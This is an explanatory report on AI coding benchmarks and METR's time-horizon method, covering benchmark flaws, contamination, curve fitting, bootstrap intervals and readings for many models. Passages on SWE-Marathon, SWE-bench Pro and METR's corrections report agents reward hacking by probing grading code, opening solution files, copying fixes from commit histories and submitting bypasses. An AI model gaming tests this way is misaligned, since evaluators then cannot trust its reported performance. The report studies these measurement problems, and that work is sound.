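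Anthropic tried to estimate how much memorization had raised the Mythos score. According to an online summary of its system card, also titled *SWE-bench*, a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution was memorized, giving more weight to copied code and comments than to overlap that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then dropped the suspicious tasks for all models. At the reference threshold, this removed 8 to 15% of the tasks and reduced the lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. That lead had been 13.1 points on Verified, so wholesale copying doesn't explain most of it. The filter is less likely to catch partial memorization, because a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` could pass with code that is otherwise its own. *How good is Mythos?* puts the model a month or two ahead of the trend on many high-quality benchmarks. Mythos was probably a real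 improvement, but a smaller one than a 13-point lead suggests on a test with little room left for higher scores.

### SWE-bench Pro, the replacement

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company that produces training and test data, had built SWE-bench Pro to be harder than Verified. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, whereas Verified has only Python tasks, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Because some tests accept only one solution, Scale AI added a list of requirements to each task, with details taken from the original fix.

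The next day an outside programmer objected in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, which reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Claude did much of the analysis. The most common fault was that the tests accepted incomplete work, the reverse of the fault in Verified. For example, a task from the forum software NodeBB requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address. The audit also found a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, in which the original programmers had made a mistake and written it into their tests, so a correct solution fails.

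Scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents with access to each project investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

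Only some of the tasks counted as broken lower the ceiling on scores. Overly lenient tests raise scores, while misleading task descriptions and overly strict tests lower them. The agents put 4.1% of the benchmark in the lenient group and the engineers put 9.4% there. Excluding those tasks leaves 23.3% and 24.7% of the benchmark, respectively, on which good work is likely to fail. Both reviews therefore imply a ceiling of about 75 to 77%, although they disagree on the total number of broken tasks. A commenter under *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* who had audited the whole set put the share of unsolvable tasks in a similar range, at 15 to 24%.

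The best score, 80.3%, is also above that ceiling, and copying may be one reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every change. Evaluators can prevent this by deleting all history later than the issue and cutting off network access, as Epoch AI does when it runs Verified.

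SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's preferred benchmark of this kind for 18 months, and SWE-bench Pro for less than a year. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models. This costs more than collecting old pull requests, but the tests would at least be designed to judge solutions that nobody has thought of yet.

### Terminal-Bench and SWE-Marathon

Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and the evaluator checks the state in which the agent leaves the machine. The tasks include work other than fixing code, such as configuring a system. According to Claw Times, the AI Index recorded a rise in scores from 20% to 77.3%. Those figures date from spring 2026, and several stronger models have appeared since, so the best score is probably higher now. Top agents finish most of the tasks within an hour, which leaves the benchmark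 little room to measure further improvement.

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) consists of 20 tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. One is to translate Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, from Go to Rust. Others are to build a C compiler, a spreadsheet like Excel or a chat service like Slack. The team tested 13 pairings of model and scaffold, with five attempts at each task, for a total of 1,300 attempts. No pairing had a pass rate above 30%.

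Agents finished work of about this size in the compiler and the Bun port, but under different conditions. Carlini's 16 agents had two weeks, and Sumner watched over his for most of 11 days. In SWE-Marathon, an agent has 2 to 10 hours, isn't told the limit and gets no help. Of the 526 failures that the team examined and attributed to the agent, 42% were code that didn't work and 31% were timeouts. Some of the attempts that timed out might have passed with more time, so the score partly measures speed.

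The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, but the median was 7.6 million because a few very large attempts raised the average. The longest used 877 million. The model wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and nearly all the rest were history that the scaffold sent again. In one attempt, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Attempts that used more tokens did no better. When Desai and colleagues ranked the attempts at each task by token use, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%.

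Long tasks also give an agent more time to look for a way around the tests. In 13.8% of the attempts, the agent appeared to start reward hacking, such as by probing the grading code or opening a solution file. In 10.2%, it submitted work that contained a bypass. The rate varied widely by model, with 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. The graders caught all 132 bypasses the audit identified. Before accepting a task, the team had an agent try to cheat on it and fixed the loopholes it found. The hidden tests are also stricter than those the agent can see. But both rates are minimums, because the team looked for cheating by having a language model read the record of each attempt, and a trick that left no trace there would have counted as an honest pass.

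The benchmark also has only 20 tasks. Each pairing made 100 attempts, and at a pass rate of 30% the usual formula gives a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The formula assumes the five attempts at each task are independent, which they aren't. If all five always had the same result, there would effectively be only 20 observations, and the standard error would be about 10 points. So 20 tasks are enough to distinguish a pass rate of 5% from one of 30%, but not 20% from 30%.

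The 30% figure is for agents as of June 2026, when the newest models in the comparison included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The best score on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, so 30% may not be a lasting limit.

Scoring weeks of work as a single pass or fail also discards a lot of information. An agent that ported most of Kubernetes but failed the final check would score the same zero as one that wrote nothing. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents in *The Horizon Gap* and concluded that a single pass/fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that many researchers now examine the individual steps instead.

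### Joining benchmarks into one scale

No benchmark has stayed useful for the whole period since 2022. Models were already scoring near the maximum on HumanEval before SWE-bench Verified existed, and Claude 2 would presumably score zero on SWE-Marathon. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to link such tests so that old and new models can be compared on the same scale, even if they never took the same test.

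The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and a computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best match all the published scores at once.

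In an invented example, two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, but the old one has difficulty 0 and the new one has difficulty 4. A model with capability 2 scores 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. A later model with capability 6 scores 99.8% and 88%. The gain is 12 points on the old benchmark, 76 points on the new one, and 4 units on the common scale. This calculation is possible only if some models have been tested on both benchmarks, because only their scores can be used to estimate how much harder the new one is.

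Faults in the underlying benchmarks also distort the scale. In the simple form above, the formula assumes that a perfect model scores 100%. On Verified, a model that solves every sound task and none of the faulty ones scores 83.6%, so the formula places its capability only about 1.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however good the model is. Contamination has the opposite effect and raises the estimate. Using many benchmarks reduces these errors, as long as they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

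Because the index covers mathematics, science and other fields as well as code, a model that improves only at coding will gain less on it than its coding scores suggest. The index also doesn't measure what a run cost or how much the scaffold contributed. A four-point gain means that a model is likely to do better on tests, but it doesn't show whether an agent could do a job that takes a programmer a day.

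### A unit that outlives the benchmark

The best score on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%, and the best score on the harder SWE-bench Pro later reached 80.3%. A benchmark's pass rates lose their meaning once people stop using it, because later models have no scores on it to compare. Pass rates also don't measure whether a maintainer would merge the code.

OpenAI's developers estimated how long a programmer who knew what to do would need for each fix in Verified. Of the 500 tasks, they put 196 at under 15 minutes and 45 at over an hour. Desai and colleagues estimated that their tasks would take 40 hours or more. These estimates remain meaningful to readers who have never heard of either benchmark.

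Converting a pass rate into human time afterwards works badly, though. The commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* tried it with Verified, using task times estimated from the projects' commit histories. When the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, the estimated 50% time horizon rose from 6 hours to 34.4. The commenter had never published the method, because without a known ceiling the horizons "could really be anything". Fewer than one in ten Verified tasks takes even an hour, so the 34-hour estimate comes almost entirely from extrapolating far beyond the tasks the models attempted.

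## How a task time horizon is calculated

Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's method in March 2025. It uses tasks of very different lengths and measures how long people take on most of them, whereas the 34-hour estimate relied on short tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, express the 50% time horizon as h = p⁻¹(0.5). Here p(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks that take people time t, and its inverse, p⁻¹, gives the task length for a given success rate. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the 80% horizon. Most of the work in calculating a horizon is estimating p(t) from a limited number of tasks.

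### Tasks from one second to 30 hours

The 2025 study used 170 tasks from three sets.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) |
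| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Make a script that trains a language model run as fast as possible without changing what it does |

HCAST covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning. The full benchmark has 189 tasks in 78 families of similar tasks, according to *Think Fast* (2026), and METR used about half of the tasks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended research problems in machine learning. Software scores every task in all three sets. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private so that models don't train on them.

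METR wrote the SWAA tasks because the older models failed all the other tasks. One task set could not have covered six years of models, as the pass rates below show. A dash means the study reports no result.

| Model | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 98% | 23% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 54% | 7% |
| o3 | – | 65% | 40% |

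GPT-2's context window is too short for METR's scaffold, so Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on the longer tasks without running it. That seems safe, since the much stronger GPT-3 solved none of them. The team wrote the SWAA tasks without seeing how models did on them, to avoid favouring any model. They started with 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one person got wrong.

Few tasks fall between SWAA's 15-second questions and HCAST tasks of a few minutes, so horizon estimates in that range are less certain. METR calls this first collection TH1 and has revised it as TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026.

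### Timing people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, while METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a separate web application, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would be most of the time measured for a two-second task.

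A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because it predicts agents' success better. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, estimates that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

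Failed attempts don't count toward a task's rating. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Many people failed for reasons that don't apply to models, such as boredom or lack of expertise in the subject, and the pay scheme encouraged them to give up early and move on to an easier task. But leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because only the people who were quick enough to finish affect the rating. The effect is strongest on the longest tasks, where fewer than half of the attempts usually succeeded, and it probably makes the best agents' horizons too low.

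Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to the people who attempted the tasks. These people had a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low for the same reasons, so an agent with a two-hour horizon isn't necessarily better than a professional.

RE-Bench fixes the time and measures the score. People worked for about eight hours to get the best score they could. An agent succeeds if it reaches the average score of the people who spent seven to nine hours.

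METR had no usable human completion times for 21 HCAST tasks, so it estimated them from quality-control runs and similar tasks. In TH1.1, 29% of tasks lack measured times, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR acknowledges that this group includes most of the longer tasks, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the newest models' horizons and make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

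### Running the agents

Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the 2025 study. METR has since reduced this to six, according to its page for new estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Agents get the same tools as the people did.

Most of the models in the study ran in a simple scaffold that gave them a command line and Python. Because o1 used these tools poorly, METR gave it a more elaborate scaffold. At each step o1 proposed six commands and rated them, and the scaffold ran the highest-rated one. METR's engineers spent two to three weeks trying to get good results from o1 and about as long on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but little time on the other models. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models could do.

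Spending more money on the agents might also have improved their results. Over 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost at an assumed $143.61 an hour. Letting the agents run for longer would probably not have helped much, since most models stopped improving well before they reached their limit. Running several attempts and choosing the best one is more promising.

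The calculation counts each run as a success or a failure, so METR converts graded scores using a threshold for each task. Software and human reviewers now also check for reward hacking, and METR corrects the scores of runs that passed by cheating.

### Fitting the curve

METR then fits a logistic curve, which has an S shape, to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

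- **P(success)** is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task.
- **t** is the task's human time.
- **h** is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit as t.
- **b** is the slope, which describes how quickly the agent's chances fall as tasks get longer.
- **log2** counts doublings, so log2 h − log2 t is the number of times t has to double to reach h.
- **exp** raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets.

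If a task is as long as the horizon, the difference of the logarithms is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is 1/2. The chance is higher for shorter tasks and lower for longer ones. Each doubling of the human time multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^(−b). The larger b is, the fewer doublings it takes for the agent to go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing.

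A computer picks the h and b that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely, with a small penalty for extreme values. In March 2026 METR found a mistake in this penalty and corrected its estimates.

Tasks that have near-copies count less than those that don't. HCAST includes families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can do one can often do the rest. Each task in a family of n tasks therefore gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times.

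The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, so the result is in hours and minutes, and METR can calculate one agent's horizon without knowing how other agents did. This method assumes that difficulty for agents rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and found that difficulty hardly rises across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

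They also compared METR's curve with a version in which all agents have the same slope. They fitted each version to part of the data and checked how well it predicted the rest. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures, so much of the variation in slope between agents may be noise. With a shared slope, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so a chart of 80% horizons ranks the agents in the same order as a chart of 50% horizons.

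### Worked example: Claude Opus 4.5

METR's first published estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two values determine the whole curve. This report calculated the slope and percentages that follow from those values; METR did not publish them.

1. Convert to minutes: h is 289, and the 80% horizon is 27.
2. Count the doublings between them: log2(289/27) is 3.42.
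3. At an 80% chance of success, the odds are 4 to 1. The formula gives odds of exp(b × 3.42), so b is ln(4)/3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.
4. Put any other task length into the formula to get the chance of success.

| Human time of the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

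Each doubling of task length multiplies the agent's odds of success by about two thirds, so the agent still has a fair chance on tasks more than three times as long as its horizon.

The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. In the 2025 study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.54 to 0.69. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is almost 11 times shorter. With a slope of 0.6 and the same 50% horizon, its 80% horizon would have been 58 minutes.

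This comparison may understate how reliable Opus 4.5 was on half-hour tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. When an agent gets better at very long tasks, its curve flattens, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does as well as before on short tasks. METR points this out and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

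The formula gives even stranger results at very high success rates, where it fits the data poorly. It puts the 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 7 seconds, although several older models got every SWAA question right, including those that take people longer than 7 seconds.

### How wide the interval is

METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The calculation, called a bootstrap, estimates how different the result might have been with a different sample of tasks:

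1. Draw task families at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. For each task, draw from the agent's runs in the same way.
4. Fit the curve to this new data set and record the horizon.
5. Repeat thousands of times (10,000 in the 2025 study), and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the horizons.

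The upper limit for Opus 4.5 is about 11 times the lower one, a gap of 3.5 doublings, or about two years of progress at the study's average rate of growth. A single estimate for a strong model is therefore a poor way to tell whether progress has sped up in the past few months.

Intervals used to be narrower, running from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs some tasks that an agent can solve and some that it can't, to bound its ability from both sides. In TH1, only 14 tasks took people eight hours or more. When an agent solves some of those, little evidence remains to set an upper limit. METR (2026) raised the number of these long tasks to 31 in TH1.1.

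Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If the sample contains tasks that are easy for their length, every model's horizon rises, so much of the error cancels out in a comparison. Still, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

The bootstrap also leaves out errors in measuring or estimating the human times, because it resamples the tasks and runs but keeps those times fixed.

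### From horizons to a doubling time

The final step is to plot each leading model's horizon against its release date and draw the best straight line through the logarithms:

log2 h = a + c × date

The line rises by c doublings a day, so the doubling time is 1/c days. For the models from 2019 to 2025 it is 207 days, or about seven months.

The two ends of the chart give a rough check on the doubling time. The horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days. This is a little faster than the fitted line because o3 is above it. Kwa and colleagues put the probability of such a large deviation by chance at 0.6%, a sign that growth may have sped up.

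METR's procedure doesn't build in exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it estimates horizons without using release dates, so the calculation doesn't require newer models to have longer horizons or the points to fall on a line. They criticise the horizon estimates but not the growth trend. In the 2025 study, a straight line on the logarithmic chart explains at least 96% of the variation between models, and linear growth fits badly.

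A good fit to past data is weaker evidence about the future. Growth that will eventually level off looks exponential in its early stages, so the data up to 2025 can't rule out a slowdown. Acceleration is also possible. A system that could do any task people can, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so growth would have to become faster than exponential before such a system appeared.

### How robust the trend was

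Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis with different weights, penalties and scoring rules, and the trend changed little. They also multiplied each task's human time by a random factor, based on how much people's times varied, and this had only minor effects. The tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so an error of a factor of two or three in one task's time moves that task only slightly along the chart.

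An error that changes all horizons by the same factor affects forecasts much less than an error in the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a 39-minute horizon. At one doubling every 218 days, an earlier estimate of the trend, models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) 4.8 years after o1's release. This would take 0.6 years longer if every horizon were half as long as measured, and 4.8 years longer if the doubling time were twice as long.

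Some changes to the data did affect the slope.

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| All task sets, 2019 to 2025, 50% horizon | 207 days |
| The same, 80% horizon | 204 days |
| HCAST and RE-Bench only, models from 2023 to 2025 | 172 days |
| All task sets, models from 2024 | 143 days |
| SWE-bench Verified, late 2023 to 2024 | About 70 days |

The 80% row is weak support for the main result because both horizons come from the same curves. The 172-day figure is within the margin of error of the 207-day figure. The faster growth among the 2024 models is based on very few data points, and Kwa and colleagues avoided claiming that the trend had changed. Their central estimate for reaching a one-month horizon was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster trend held.

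### The same method on other tasks

SWE-bench Verified was a natural test for the method because its developers had already estimated how long each fix would take. Progress was also exponential there, but the doubling time was 70 days, about half the 143 days on METR's own tasks. The difference is largest for the weaker models.

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
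| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

Kwa and colleagues suspected that the time estimates made growth look too fast. The developers who gave the estimates had imagined an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the project. When METR asked people without that preparation to do four fixes labelled "under 15 minutes", they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. If easy tasks take longer than their labels, then weak models, which solve mostly easy tasks, have longer horizons than calculated. Correcting this would slow the measured growth and bring it closer to METR's other results. The explanation is plausible, but four tasks are too few to prove it.

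METR then tested agents on real issues from one of its own software projects. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers on the same issues. In one case, a maintainer fixed an error in 5 minutes and a contractor needed 81. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. Three models failed, in about 30 attempts, to add simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes. METR tested only a handful of issues, but the result affects how to read every horizon, because the hours are those of a capable outsider, such as a freelancer or new employee, not someone who knows the code.

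In the third test, Kwa and colleagues measured what they call messiness by checking the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that make real work harder, including unclear success criteria, a changing environment and mistakes that can't be undone. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than eight, while writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Among tasks of the same length, each additional feature lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

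However, agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the other half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates in both halves rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is evidence that agents weren't improving only on tidy problems. METR had no tasks as messy as a research project, so the evidence doesn't cover those.

### Common misreadings

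A five-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours. According to METR, an agent is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, largely because it needs fewer steps and often writes the code in one go.

A model fails some tasks shorter than its time horizon and completes some longer ones. In the worked example, Opus 4.5 fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes a third of 16-hour ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* is therefore inaccurate when it describes the horizon as "the longest task that the model can complete".

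The 50% is an average across tasks, and an agent's success rate on individual tasks near its horizon can be much higher or lower. METR reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks.

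Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar and that a chart based on it doesn't address reliability. He is right that a long 50% horizon doesn't make an agent dependable, and METR agrees that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Marcus adds that METR's tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement if it required a success rate of 80% or 95%. That is a fair point at 80%, subject to the problem with the two-number curve, but METR can't measure much higher rates with its current tasks. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

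The chart also covers a much narrower range of work than its readers often assume. METR's tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and none of them involves working with colleagues. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that people have used the chart to argue that human-level AI is close, that catastrophe is near, and that AI could replace whole departments. A 1,000-hour task, in METR's sense, is work that can't easily be split up, such as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals the next fault. A thousand one-hour problems don't qualify, because a thousand people could finish them in an hour.

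Time horizons can differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to areas such as mathematics, self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too. They were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to see and operate a screen.

The method doesn't always work, even within software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of success, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. METR does not explain this result in its note.

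## Time-horizon readings from GPT-2 to late 2026

METR has published time horizons for more than 30 models since March 2025. In that time it has changed its tasks twice and corrected its curve-fitting once, so a reading means little unless the reader knows which version of the tasks and curve-fitting produced it.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – | TH1 |
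| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – | TH1 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – | TH1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 min | – | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | TH1.1, January 2026 |
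| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | TH1.1, January 2026 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 h | – | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h | TH1.1, corrected |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 h | Unreliable | TH1.1, corrected |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Measured June 2026 | 11, 71 or over 270 h | – | TH1.1, corrected |
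| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – | TH2, press accounts |

Readings are directly comparable only if they have the same entry in the last column. GPT-4 is an exception even then, because METR ran it on the newer tasks with its old testing software, before OpenAI retired the model. The three oldest models have no TH1.1 value because METR would have had to rework its scaffold for them. The figures for o1 and GPT-5.2 and the interval for Opus 4.6 come from Lee, who puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at twice GPT-5.2's.

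The list is also incomplete. METR needs at least one to two weeks and about 1,000 runs to measure each model, and it warns readers not to treat its chart as a full record of the most capable models. In mid-August 2026 the chart still had no reading for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### TH1.1: more long tasks and new software

METR (2026) explained in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so they could not measure agents that were much stronger. In January it had therefore enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised 53 tasks, changing the definition, the human time or both. The added tasks came from HCAST and had passed METR's quality checks only after the 2025 study. Most of the removed or revised tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that allowed reward hacking.

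The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 in TH1 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31, compared with six of the 14. The share with a measured time fell from 43% to 16%.

METR remeasured 14 models. The new readings generally fell within the old intervals, but they moved in a pattern.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
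| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

Readings fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which makes the growth line steeper. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. GPT-5's reading rose by more than half, although the model had not changed. If horizons double every four months, that increase equals about two and a half months of progress.

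METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK government's AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
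| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different scores in the two systems. Both did better in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them. On the new tasks, METR tried three models in both systems and got almost the same horizons for each, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. METR therefore attributes most of the change in the readings to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

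### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the curve's penalty for extreme values, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR first put Opus 4.6 at 14 hours 30 minutes and now puts it at 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 17% lower. A full 20% cut would lower the January reading for Opus 4.5 from 320 to 256 minutes.

A fault of this kind can affect new models more than old ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks and the set has few longer tasks. A curve with a slope of 0.60 per doubling of task length reaches 50% at 5.0 hours, but if the penalty flattens the slope to 0.55, it reaches 50% at 5.7 hours. An older model with a ten-minute horizon has plenty of shorter and longer tasks, so its successes and failures determine the horizon almost regardless of the slope.

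The correction was small compared with the uncertainty in the readings. It lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by two and a half hours, while the corrected interval is 61 hours wide.

### Running out of hard tasks

Dividing the two limits of each interval by the estimate shows where the uncertainty grew.

| Model | Version | Lower limit ÷ estimate | Upper limit ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1 | 0.50 | 1.7 |
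| GPT-5 | TH1 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | TH1 | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 0.38 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, corrected | 0.42 | 5.5 |

The lower limit stays near half the estimate, but the upper limit rises when a model leaves few tasks unsolved. METR considered the first upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, over 20 hours, likely to be noise, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

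METR's bootstrap adds to the problem. If an agent reliably fails only three task families, about 5% of the random redraws will contain none of them. The interval excludes only the highest 2.5% of results, so its upper limit comes from one of these redraws, in which the agent failed only occasionally, by chance. With six such families, the chance of missing them all drops to about 0.2%, and the problem largely disappears.

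TH1.1 nearly halved the relative upper limit for Opus 4.5. Less than a month later, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the new set, and its upper limit was 66 hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. The lower limit of five hours still shows that Opus 4.6 was well beyond the models of early 2025, but not how far it was ahead of Opus 4.5.

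In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The reading implies that the model can be expected to complete at least half of tasks that take people about 16 hours, whereas Opus 4.5 could already be expected to complete about a third. The newsletter *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* therefore understated the result when it described the model as completing some of these tasks.

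### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got 11, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the agent cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust.

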